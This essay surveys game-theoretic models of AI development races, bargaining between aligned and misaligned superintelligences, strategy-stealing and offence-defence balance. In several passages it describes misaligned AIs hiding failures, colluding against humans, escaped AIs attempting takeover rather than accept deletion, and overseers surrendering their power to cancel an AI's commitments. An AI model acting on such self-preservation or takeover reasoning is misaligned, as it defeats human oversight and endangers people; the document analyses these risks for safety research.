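The labs race because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan measures the effect of both as the reduction in accumulated danger that a lab requires before it accepts an extra month of delay. Under a common rule for all labs, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. With three labs that each count a third of the danger, the required reduction triples to 0.75 points. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

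We can't infer from these figures how dangerous the real race is. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research, and chose a strength of competition that produces that share. He also assumes that adding labs doesn't add danger if every lab keeps the same research share. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. The model can't reproduce a 50 per cent share when the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, so it is least useful for the fastest intelligence explosions.

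Competition can slow firms down as well as speed them up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes wait too long because they would rather learn from a rival's experiments than run their own. It also finds that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are more alike. The similarity between frontier developers may therefore make them hurry, as well as making their failures correlated.

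### When second place is worth something

Most of these models have a single winner. If several superintelligences survive and divide the world's resources, the second project also gets something, so its developers have less reason to cut corners. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to lower enmity (e). When five teams don't know anyone's capability, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

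Tan calculates how large the loser's share would have to be. With his formula and the earlier numbers, a player gains from deploying first once the prize is worth more than 20 if the loser gets nothing, 40 if the loser gets a quarter, and 100 if the loser gets 40 per cent. When both players' losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 420. The loser has to get about 48 per cent for the two thresholds to match. This figure gets closer to half as the catastrophe gets worse, so a small share for the loser isn't enough when the stakes are very high.

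A share of this kind reduces racing only if its size doesn't depend on speed. If projects expect to bargain over resources according to their strength, as Deep-2 and Agent-4 do in Veld's scenario, every week of lead may still get a project a larger share. The projects would still be competing, though less fiercely than if there could be only one winner.

Developers could instead agree to a windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits from AI, before anyone knows who will win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a clause to a race model and finds that, when there is no clear leader, agreeing to it early can in theory bring full safety and still leave every firm better off. The benefit is greatest when the race is most dangerous. But the clause would have to hold after one party became far more powerful than the rest, and a misaligned system would have no reason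 to honour its developer's promise.

### Can a leader spend its lead on safety?

A project that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead. If that is the main hope for safety, speeding up now may be a way to go slower later. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes this paradox for the United States, which has more time to pause at the dangerous stage the further it gets ahead of China.

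Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known argument in 2024 that the United States should build a lead in AI and use it for safety. He doubted that the United States and China could agree to slow down together. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post that argues against him, quotes him calling a safety treaty "fanciful".

A leading project may have too little time to make its AI safe before rivals catch up. The leads between American companies have lately been about seven weeks, and China's models have trailed America's by about seven months. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays arrival by up to 12 months, longer than either lead, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent, which is still high. Kokotajlo also thinks a few months would probably be too short. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he points out that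 misaligned AIs might hide their failures until it was too late, and that developers might have to stop and redo their work several times.

The lead may also shrink as the leader tries to extend it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of racing to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of AI whoever won. Fear could lead to war as much as real weakness could. Because countries can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, they might misjudge each other's strength, and a state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike early in a crisis.

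Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could create the rival it was meant to beat. In an earlier paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this central to their case against treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game a player can only lose by holding back, because the other side's choice is already fixed. In reality, racing makes it more likely that the other side will race too. (The two papers share two authors, so they aren't independent support for each other.)

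I find no contradiction in thinking that a large lead is useful and that racing for it is a mistake.

 A lead that already exists gives its owner time, while the effort to get one uses up time and alarms the other side.

Early deployment could also make the world safer by alerting the public in time, as in Veld's scenario. Tan expects such warning shots to fail, because a limited disaster doesn't reduce the advantage of being first. That is true if only the competitors respond, but a frightened public can also press governments to change the rules. For instance, governments could adopt the kind of liability Tan recommends, making a developer post a large deposit and lose it if it deploys an AI without independent safety certification.

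### One project or several?

If competition is the problem, governments could merge the competitors. In Gan's model, even going from three labs to two brings a large benefit, and a single project would have no domestic rival. Forethought agrees that merging would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but by less than it first seems. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could restrain several projects without a merger. Competition also encourages companies to scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

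The effect on China is harder to predict. Combining all Western computing power could extend the American lead, but bureaucracy could cancel out the gain. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause when it mattered.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. With several projects, outside experts can expose wrongdoing, and companies have to sell their best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its best AI for itself and work closely with the government. Someone could also more easily build secret loyalties into its systems without any rival noticing. Checks and balances could help, but the people in charge might ignore them once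 they had enough power.

This objection matters most if alignment succeeds, because merging projects leaves fewer people or groups for an aligned system to serve. People who agree about how races work may therefore favour one project if they think alignment is very unlikely without a slowdown, or several if they worry more about dictatorship. A middle course would be to run a public project alongside private ones. According to the Harris School, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve outcomes in some circumstances, partly because private firms respond by taking more care.

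### Audits without a speed limit

The race models help explain why leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions to go faster. A firm can dislike the race and still expect to do worse by leaving it. It may then ask for rules that bind everyone, and Bueno de Mesquita points out that it needn't be public-spirited to do so. Such requests are only weak evidence for the models, however, because a company might also want rules that hurt smaller rivals.

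On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one of the year's main commitments. The companies agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties, as Gan notes, and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. He expects audits to reduce risk only to the extent that they lead to more safety work, since each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

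Extra safety work may also encourage labs to speed up. In Gan's model, labs initially spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety and 50 per cent on capability research. If a rule raises the safety share to 25 per cent, they put the other 75 per cent into capability research. The risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, far above the 6 per cent achieved by a common rule on research. Better safety methods have a similar side effect. If safety research yielded a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63 per cent if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent.

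Models differ on whether one company can slow its rivals by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. With his standard numbers, a small slowdown by one of three labs has no effect on the other two, and a large one slows them only partly. He also cites an objection from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a lab that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. A voluntary promise by all the labs has a similar problem, because each would gain by breaking it.

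Political leaders have added to the pressure. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation that the United States start a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. It is uncertain whether one winner would take everything, but if a project's leaders believe it would, the project will race accordingly.

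### A slowdown with several projects

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the slowdown that the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026, would start as a deal between the United States and China. Other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain would join later. Each country would regulate its own companies and check what the other countries were doing, with no world regulator.

Kokotajlo gives four principles in the interview with Rodriguez. The first is to buy time, with steady progress every year instead of an explosion. The second is openness about research, so that outsiders can see how companies train their models and what values they instill. Axios quotes him as wanting companies to reveal "everything but the model weights". The third is to spread AI widely and let other companies and countries catch up. The fourth is to make the progress reversible, so that no one gains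 by breaking the deal.

In the mid-2030s the companies would pause once their AI was as good as the best human experts, and go no further until alignment was solved. Life would still change quickly. Countries would limit economic growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and trading permits for it. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs, and a dividend would support the rest.

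The plan removes several causes of racing that appear in the models. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every advance in capability slow down on their own to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's work moves everyone closer to the danger, so each lab takes all of that danger into account. In practice, labs would publish more slowly and less completely, so some of the competition would return.

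Less ambitious limits may achieve little. As an interim step, Kokotajlo favours making companies use 80 per cent of their computing power for customers and at most 20 per cent for research and development. By Gan's formula, cutting the research share from 50 to 20 per cent lengthens the dangerous period only from 18 to about 23 and a half months. Gan assumes that labs double their computing power every six months, which soon makes up for the smaller share. A limit on total computing power, like the one in Plan A, would address that growth directly.

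Governments would also have to detect cheating. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The planners think a secret project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

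Monitoring works best while everybody is far from superintelligence. Tan warns that it could cause a sprint near the end, when a country that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first. Plan A could leave the competitors closer together in such a sprint, because it deliberately lets others catch up and makes their progress public. Armstrong and colleagues find those conditions the most dangerous in a very decisive race. The world would also have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began, so an intelligence explosion would be faster. Kokotajlo answers that if the deal collapses, the parties should destroy the data centres they have built since it began, but they would have to do so when they trusted one another least.

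The planners put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15 per cent, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends Plan A because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

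## What share of resources would aligned systems get, and could they keep it?

Suppose two superintelligences survive, one aligned and one misaligned, and neither can destroy the other without heavy losses. Neither will accept a deal that gives it less than it could expect to win in a war. If both would lose something by fighting, they can bargain over how to divide what they save by avoiding war. Resources that nobody holds yet, nearly all of them in space, may go to whoever reaches them first.

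### First claims in space

A lead of a few weeks matters less in space than on Earth. Suppose the leader sends a probe to a star at 98 per cent of the speed of light, and its rival launches one seven weeks later at 99 per cent. The faster probe gains about half a week per light year, so it arrives first at any star more than 13 light years away. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so almost all of it would go to the side with the faster probes. The leader would do better to use its seven weeks to build more launch sites or stop its rival from launching.

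Without a rival, an aligned system would lose almost nothing by waiting to colonise space. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that our decisions might bring forward or delay colonisation by decades, while astronomical events take vastly longer. But if a rival with equally good engines claims whatever it reaches first, a delay of a few decades could lose the aligned system nearly everything. Its principals may want time to decide how to use space, but they would be under pressure to launch before they had decided. They could send probes that claim stars and wait for instructions.

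A treaty that assigned regions in advance would remove the reason to hurry, and the settlements in the AI Futures Project's stories work this way. Such a treaty lasts only while each side can defend its region or rely on someone else to enforce the boundaries, so its terms still depend on what each side could get by fighting.

### A bargain in numbers

Suppose the aligned side has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. On average, fighting would give the aligned side 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of the original resources and the misaligned side 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent. Both sides would do better than this under any peaceful split that gives the aligned side between 56 and 76 per cent. If they shared the saved fifth equally, the aligned side would get 66 per cent and the misaligned side 34 per cent.

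This calculation treats both sides as risk-neutral, caring only about the average outcome, but people usually prefer a safe share to a gamble with the same average. One way to represent this is square-root utility, in which four times the resources are worth only twice as much. War is then worth 0.7 × √0.8 ≈ 0.63 to the aligned side, about the same as a guaranteed 39 per cent share (√0.39 ≈ 0.62). An opponent who could make a single final offer could push the aligned side down to that share.

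The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory, gives a less extreme prediction. The predicted division maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, with each side's gain measured in its own utility. When both sides are risk-neutral, the result is the 66 per cent above. The table shows how it changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Least the aligned side accepts | Most the misaligned side concedes | Aligned share under the Nash rule |
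|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides risk-neutral | 56% | 76% | 66% |
| Aligned side has square-root utility | 39% | 76% | 57% |
| Aligned side counts the deaths in a war as a further loss of 10 points | 46% | 76% | 61% |
| War destroys half of everything | 35% | 85% | 60% |
| Misaligned side likes gambles (its utility is the square of its share) | 56% | 56% | 56% |

The weaker side gets a better deal when war would be more destructive, because the two sides then save more by avoiding it and share the saving equally. The aligned side also gets less because it cares about the people who would die, which is partly why the aligned system in Veld's scenario accepts only a quarter of space. In the last row, the misaligned side demands at least 44 per cent, and there is hardly any room for a deal. A system whose goal required nearly all the resources in the universe might behave like this, since a third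 would be almost useless to it.

Even when a deal would benefit both sides, they may not find it. The political scientist James Fearon, analysing why states fight wars despite the losses, stressed that they have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. In the example, suppose the misaligned side thinks its chance of winning is 60 per cent, not 30. It then demands at least 48 per cent of the resources while the aligned side demands at least 56, which adds up to more than 100 per cent. If fighting would destroy a fifth of all resources, the two sides' minimum demands are incompatible whenever their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent.

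Superintelligences might estimate their chances of winning a conflict much better than governments do. But one side's private information could be a secret weapon that works only while the other side doesn't know about it, so revealing it to get a better deal would make it useless. Each side would also know that the other has a reason to bluff.

### Why a promise may not be enough

Fearon also analyzes wars between sides that agree about their present strength but expect it to change. These sides struggle to reach a settlement because a growing power's promises are hard to trust, which is known as the commitment problem. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein left bargaining out of their model for the same reason.

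Suppose the aligned side has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have a 90 per cent chance next year, because it will have more computing power. Suppose also that war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. If the two sides agree today that the aligned side gets 66 per cent and the misaligned side 34 per cent, but nothing binds them, the aligned side can reopen the deal in a year. It could then expect 72 per cent from war and the misaligned side 8 per cent, so dividing the 20 per cent saved by avoiding war equally would give the misaligned side only 18 per cent. The misaligned side can foresee this and expects 24 per cent from fighting now, so it fights, although both sides would do better with a permanent 66–34 split.

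The aligned side could promise its rival a generous share next year. It would still prefer peace to war then as long as it kept at least 72 per cent of resources, so it could credibly offer up to 28 per cent, more than the 24 per cent the rival could expect from war today. But if the aligned side's chance of winning were going to rise above 95 per cent, the most it would have reason to concede later would be worth less to the rival than war today. The danger of war is therefore greatest when power is shifting fast, as it would be during an intelligence explosion.

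Human rulers have the same problem and have partly solved it by exchanging hostages, admitting inspectors, or handing over territory that the weaker side can defend. Superintelligences might do better by jointly designing an enforcer whose goal is to carry out the agreement, like Consensus-1 in the AI Futures Project's settlements. Then no side would have to keep a promise against its own interests.

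But the sides have to survive the transition, and neither can safely disarm until it has checked both the enforcer and whether its rival has disarmed. The people on the aligned side probably couldn't do these checks themselves, so they would have to trust their own superintelligence to do them.

An aligned system also finds it especially hard to make credible promises, because it acts for someone else. If its overseers can change its instructions, its promise is no more reliable than theirs. A misaligned AI might trust Elara-3, the aligned system in Veld's scenario, but doubt that every future American government would respect a treaty that gave away most of the galaxy. To make the deal credible, the overseers might have to give up the power to cancel it, which would remove a safeguard in case their own system was misaligned.

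### Can a side keep its share?

If the settlement holds at first and the aligned side has 66 per cent of resources, Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption implies that it would keep about that much. He imagines misaligned AI controlling 1 per cent of resources and humans, with help from aligned AI, controlling 99 per cent. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups, each group has as much as the misaligned AI and can use a strategy as good as the AI's. By symmetry, all 100 parties should expect about the same influence over the future, so humans should keep 99 per cent.

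In this argument, humans try to gain flexible influence, meaning resources and power that they can use later for whatever they decide they want. The flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want the distant future to contain. A system that wants to make paperclips must first acquire energy, materials and security. Humans need the same things, and can decide later what to do with them.

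The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed way to win such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) says this proof almost never applies directly to competition between AIs. Christiano relies instead on mathematical results about coalitions in games where the players' payoffs always add up to 1. One covers only a very narrow type of game, and the other assumes that the coalition has a certain size and knows the other players' strategies in advance. The 2021 paper still describes the idea as useful for thinking about competition, even though the theorems don't establish it.

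The assumption requires only that whenever a misaligned system has a good way to gain influence, a group of humans of similar strength has an equally good one, which needn't be a copy. A majority may also have better options than copying, since it can stop the minority from doing something harmful. But a minority can't always copy a majority. For example, a group gains more from working only with people who share its values if those values are common.

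Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail but concludes that it is a good enough approximation to start from. One critic agrees with most of the details but concludes that the assumption is "more-or-less totally false". The critic notes that misaligned AIs could use wars, pandemics and food shortages against humans, who couldn't hurt them in the same way. People would also be quarrelling among themselves, obeying laws and customs, and unsure what they wanted.

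Both sides of this dispute list nearly the same failures but disagree about how large they are, which depends on when the competition takes place. The critic has the better case during a struggle on Earth, where people are fragile and institutions are unreliable. Several of these failures would be much smaller after a settlement, with aligned superintelligence in charge of a defended territory.

### The alignment tax compounds

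The most important failure on Christiano's list is that people might be able to build very capable AIs but not aligned ones. In the extreme case, an aligned side couldn't exist. In a milder case, it exists but is held back by an alignment tax, for example because its developers forbid the fastest ways of thinking or people have to approve important decisions.

The effect of such a tax depends on whether it reduces the aligned side's resources once or slows their growth. If the aligned side loses 10 per cent of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, its share falls only from 66 to 64 per cent. A tax on growth is far more serious. If the misaligned side doubles its resources every year and the aligned side takes slightly longer for each doubling, the aligned side's share keeps falling.

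| Extra time per doubling | Aligned share at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 63% | 60% |
| 10% | 66% | 51% | 36% | 14% |

Growth at this rate would eventually reach physical limits. The Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses, so power use could double about 44 times before a civilisation captured all of it. After that, further growth would have to wait for probes to reach other stars. But by then the aligned side would already have lost most of its share to the 10 per cent tax. So the aligned side needs either a very small tax on growth or a treaty that limits how fast both sides grow.

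The tax might not last, however. An aligned superintelligence could work on alignment and find ways to make its successors safe without slowing them down. In *AI 2027*, Safer-1 is far slower than the misaligned Agent-4 at first, but its successors catch up because they have more computing power. The aligned side still loses ground while the tax lasts, but it can withstand that loss if it starts with a large enough advantage.

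The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this technical tax from a tax that comes from the content of the AI's values. Even if aiming an AI at a chosen goal took no extra resources, a system whose goals included honesty and respect for others' rights would have to refuse strategies that its rivals could use. Better alignment methods wouldn't remove this disadvantage, because an AI that gave up those values to compete would no longer be what its principals wanted.

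People's preference for living well now also reduces the aligned side's share, because a rival that cares only about the distant future can invest everything. If the aligned side uses half of its 66 per cent for people alive today and invests the rest, it invests 33 units against its rival's 34, or 49 per cent of the total invested. If it invests only a tenth, its share is 16 per cent. Christiano regards this mainly as a one-time loss and notes that a majority could recover some of it by taxing those who save. A superintelligence could also make resources so plentiful that a comfortable life for everyone might need far less than half of the aligned side's share.

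### What people add to a side, and what they cost it

Human support gives an aligned system an advantage, especially early on. People own the data centres, power stations and chip factories, and they command the armies. An aligned system can ask for their help openly, while a misaligned one has to hide its aims, buy support or deceive people into giving it. This advantage shrinks as machines take over the work, because a government that depends on AI to run its factories and defences has less to offer an AI ally.

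Openness can also help in dealings with other AIs. A system that keeps its reasoning readable, has a public training record and admits outside inspectors can offer evidence that it keeps its word. Other parties can then make agreements with it that they wouldn't risk with a secretive rival. But inspectors may also discover the open system's weaknesses. And a misaligned system could make credible promises too, either by being honest about what it wants or by building an enforcer whose goals others can check.

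One disadvantage for aligned systems is that they have to keep people alive. An AI can run on machines underground, but people need food, clean air and protection from disease. A misaligned side could threaten all of these without needing them itself, though its chips and power supply might be vulnerable. Moving people into shelters would protect them, but they would dislike living there. Christiano thinks the extreme option of storing humans and reviving them later would probably work but almost certainly won't be necessary.

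People's minds are also open to attack. If an aligned system does whatever its overseers want, a rival can influence it by changing what they want. The overseers could protect themselves by communicating only under strict controls, but they may be unwilling to cut themselves off from other people. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. A simple slogan might win more converts than a complicated view about what makes life good, and supporters of the complicated view couldn't copy the slogan's success.

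An AI that defers to people may also lose to one that doesn't, because people make mistakes about what they want and how to get it. It might have to pass over strategies that nobody on its side could understand. Christiano answers that the overseers could ask the AI to gather resources for them by any acceptable means and make sure that they stay in control of those resources. The AI would then choose the strategies, planning at a superhuman level, and people would make the important choices later. However, they would have to rely on their AI to tell them whether they were still in control.

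### When caring about the outcome is a weakness

Some strategies are hard to copy because they put at risk something that only one side cares about. In one of Christiano's examples, 99 per cent of agents have one set of values and 1 per cent have another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't respond with the same threat, because nobody would believe it was ready to destroy what it was trying to protect. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is.

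The reckless side can gain even if nobody carries out a threat. In the following game, A and B can each use a weapon that brings its user victory 60 per cent of the time and otherwise ruins both sides. A moves first and can use the weapon, pass or surrender. If A passes, B has the same choices. If B also passes, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. B, the reckless side, values its own victory at 3 and every other outcome at 0. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and ruin at 0.

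If A passes, B will use the weapon, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 it would get from passing. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while using the weapon is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. B wins everything, and neither side takes any risk. A loses because it thinks a world run by B is much better than no world, while B doesn't think the same about a world run by A.

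If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would use the weapon first. So this kind of surrender is most likely when the rival's victory would be tolerable, for example because the rival would let people live comfortably on Earth. An aligned side could try to avoid surrendering by committing in advance never to give in. This would work only if the rival believed the commitment. If the rival didn't, the aligned side would have to either break its word or accept the disaster.

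People who think that shares would be fairly stable reply that most of this danger disappears once alignment works well and the parties care mainly about long-run resources. They argue that one side's gain is then the other's loss, and that neither side has much reason to value destruction for its own sake. But even if the parties always reach a deal, the ability to threaten destruction can affect the terms. In the game above, A gets nothing even though the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for both sides.

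### Would misaligned systems unite against humans?

With three or more systems, each has to consider which others to ally with. Suppose one aligned system and two misaligned ones are equally strong, and any two can defeat the third. The misaligned systems could combine and take half of everything each. But the aligned system could offer one of them 60 per cent to change sides, and the other misaligned system could then offer that one 70 per cent to stay. Under any division, some pair could do better by leaving the third out. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core, and its structure gives no reason to expect any particular alliance.

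Two misaligned systems may want things as different from each other as from what we want, so not sharing human goals doesn't by itself make them natural allies. They could still have reasons to cooperate. Both may expect developers to shut them down or retrain them if people stay in charge, and they may understand each other well if they come from the same original model. A misaligned partner is also easier to satisfy than an aligned one in one respect, because it doesn't insist on keeping billions of people safe.

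Such a coalition can be peaceful among its members but disastrous for everyone else, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Verification and enforcement would strengthen these coalitions, because the methods that let an aligned system trust a misaligned one would also let two misaligned systems trust each other.

The aligned side's best response may be to reward misaligned systems for betraying each other. Say two misaligned systems have a 30 per cent chance of taking over the world together and would divide it equally. Each expects 15 per cent on average. If the aligned side offers 20 per cent to whichever system exposes the plot first, a system does better by exposing it if it thinks the aligned side is more than 75 per cent likely to keep its promise. Each plotter also risks the other accepting first. A reputation for keeping promises to AIs, including misaligned ones, would therefore be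 very valuable to the aligned side before any such plot began.

Some people doubt that misaligned AIs would need to take over. If AIs work and invest much better than humans, they can become far richer lawfully and avoid the risks of a war. They may also want to preserve property rights, because newer AIs will eventually make them obsolete too, and a legal system that lets the strong rob the weak would then endanger them. Similarly, most human workers don't try to confiscate the savings of people over 80, even though people that age do little of the work.

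The weakness of this argument is that AIs could agree on laws that protect one another but not humans. Retired people have votes, relatives and the sympathy of younger people who expect to grow old. Humans in an economy of misaligned AIs might have none of these, and their land and materials might be worth more to the AIs than any goods or services humans could sell. Property rights would protect humans best if AIs could not cancel human claims without endangering their own.

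Even if the law held, it would protect people's property but not their share of all resources. Humans could become many times richer while AIs acquired 99.99 per cent of the total. Peaceful competition could therefore divide space in almost the same way as a takeover, though it would be far better for the people alive at the time.

### Competition over millions of years

A settlement that lasts for a century may still fail later. Bostrom has argued that competition could in the long run favour minds without leisure, art or perhaps even consciousness, if these use up resources and don't help the minds compete. The economist Robin Hanson has described how a race to colonise space might "burn the cosmic commons", with each group using up the stars it reaches to get to the next ones sooner.

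Carlsmith separates two problems that such arguments often treat as one. If all the competitors would prefer a slower, less wasteful race, they can in principle agree to have one. The harder problem is competitors that value expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith calls their values "locust-like", though he has misgivings about the label. A paperclip maker has a reason to accept a speed limit, because it would rather save the galaxy's metal for paperclips, but a system that simply likes to spread and consume would gain nothing from one.

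In a simple model, two civilisations each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can spend part of what it owns on the race, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending. If they agree not to race and split the second galaxy equally, each ends up with 1 galaxy's worth of resources. If they race, each does best by spending half of what it has, so each keeps 0.25, gains 0.5 and ends up with 0.75. Racing wastes a quarter of the two galaxies' combined resources, so both civilisations would prefer a treaty.

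If one of them is locust-like and spends its entire half galaxy, the other's best reply is to spend about 0.21, which leaves it with 0.29 and wins it another 0.29. It ends with about 0.59 galaxies and its rival with 0.71. It falls behind, but it isn't wiped out in a single round. If there were many more rounds, though, the rival could use its larger holdings to gain more each time.

The researcher Carl Shulman replies that a patient altruist can expand as aggressively as a locust and postpone everything else. In the model, it would also spend its whole half galaxy in the first round and so win half of the second. It would start using resources for happy lives only when there was nothing left to race for. Shulman concludes that, through this kind of strategy-stealing, a system with good values could compete while losing almost nothing.

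He argues that patience would be only a slight disadvantage. A probe that carries enough knowledge to rebuild an industrial civilisation has to store an enormous amount of data anyway, so an instruction to create worthwhile lives at the end would add almost nothing to its mass. He suggests the extra load might slow a probe by a trillionth, which would put it only a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of 10 billion light years. Random differences in the distances between stars would matter more.

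The expansion of the universe also helps, because it carries distant galaxies out of reach and so ends the race before a speed disadvantage of a trillionth has time to matter. If the reachable universe were endless, even that small a difference would eventually let the faster civilisation surround the slower one. Spending extra resources on speed also becomes pointless near the end of the race, because few stars are left to claim.

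Finally, digital instructions can stay the same over very long periods. Living things mutate when they reproduce, and natural selection favours the mutants that spread fastest, but probes can carry several copies of their goals, compare the copies and correct errors. A civilisation that begins with good values could therefore keep them through millions of generations of probes, if it gets the instructions right before launch.

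Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much faster a civilisation can travel by using more resources. Raising a probe's speed from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and saves about 9,100 years on a journey of a million light years. Raising it again to 99.99 per cent more than triples the energy but saves only another 900 years. Even then, a probe needs very little energy compared with a star's output. With perfectly efficient equipment, the Sun's output in one second could launch about 61,000 one-tonne probes at 99.99 per cent of light speed, or about 400 if each also carried enough fuel to stop using an ideal engine.

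These figures favour Shulman, because a civilisation could get close to the maximum speed without burning a noticeable part of its stars. But a competitor could also use extra resources to send more probes, or armed ones to attack those already there. If defenders usually win in space, whoever arrives first with a modest force can keep a star and use the rest of its energy as it likes. If attackers usually win, every holder has to keep arming against neighbours who may enjoy building weapons, and patience is never rewarded because the competition never ends. Nobody has fought a war between stars, so it seems too early to be confident in either answer.

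An aligned side could try to prevent locust-like systems from ever becoming powerful. Several superintelligences could agree not to create them and let an enforcer inspect new colonies. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this kind of control. He also finds it frightening, because an authority that can decide which values may exist anywhere could become a tyranny or stop civilisation from changing. And if one of the negotiating systems already has locust-like values, the ban would apply to that system too, so the others could impose it only if that system were too weak to refuse.

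## What damage could a late or rogue project still do?

A project that starts years late will never disarm the leaders or win much of space, but could still do enormous damage because some harms cost far less to cause than to prevent. The offence-defence balance compares these two costs. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) divide the defender's investment by the smallest investment an attacker needs to expect success, so a higher number favours the attacker. If a city has spent $1 billion on protection and an attacker needs $1 million to get through, the balance is 1,000.

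In the invented example from the start, careless project C ends up with 10 per cent of all resources, and A and B hold the other 90. If C's system is misaligned and A and B defend themselves together, they can outspend it nine to one, which protects them against any form of attack with a balance below 9. A group with a millionth of the world's resources would need a form of attack with a balance near a million, and perhaps none exists. But attackers can choose which form of attack to use, so defenders have to plan for the one with the highest balance.

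### Careless developers, malicious users and escaped AIs

A careless late developer wants a product or national prestige and doesn't want to hurt anyone. It needs chips, staff, electricity and usually a large data centre, so governments can find it, and it has property to lose. It could still do damage because it doesn't believe its own system is dangerous.

A malicious user can do damage with only access to someone else's system. Alignment can make this problem worse, because a system that does what its user wants will also help a murderer. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing.

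An escaped AI has no owner controlling it and no fixed location, and it has to steal, rent or trade for computing power. It may not want to destroy anything, but Barten and Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that an AI which expects its developers to delete it has little to lose. Such an AI would prefer a takeover attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success to certain deletion, even if an AI under less threat would wait.

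Barten and Martin also note that the law treats these cases differently. The owner of an escaped AI will normally agree that others should stop it. A careless developer or an owner who ordered the attack won't, so defenders may have to wait until the AI breaks a law. A private security company can do little outside its clients' own computers, police can't act beyond their territory, and an army that strikes abroad may start a war. The rogue can hack, steal and bribe anywhere. But defenders have lawful money, public trust and the help of the authorities, and Barten and Martin leave open which side benefits more overall.

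### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He imagines that physicists had instead discovered how to set off the same explosion with household materials. Secrecy would fail because other people would make the same discovery. Even in his optimistic version, governments would have to confiscate everyday objects, pay informers and raid homes, and many cities would still be destroyed.

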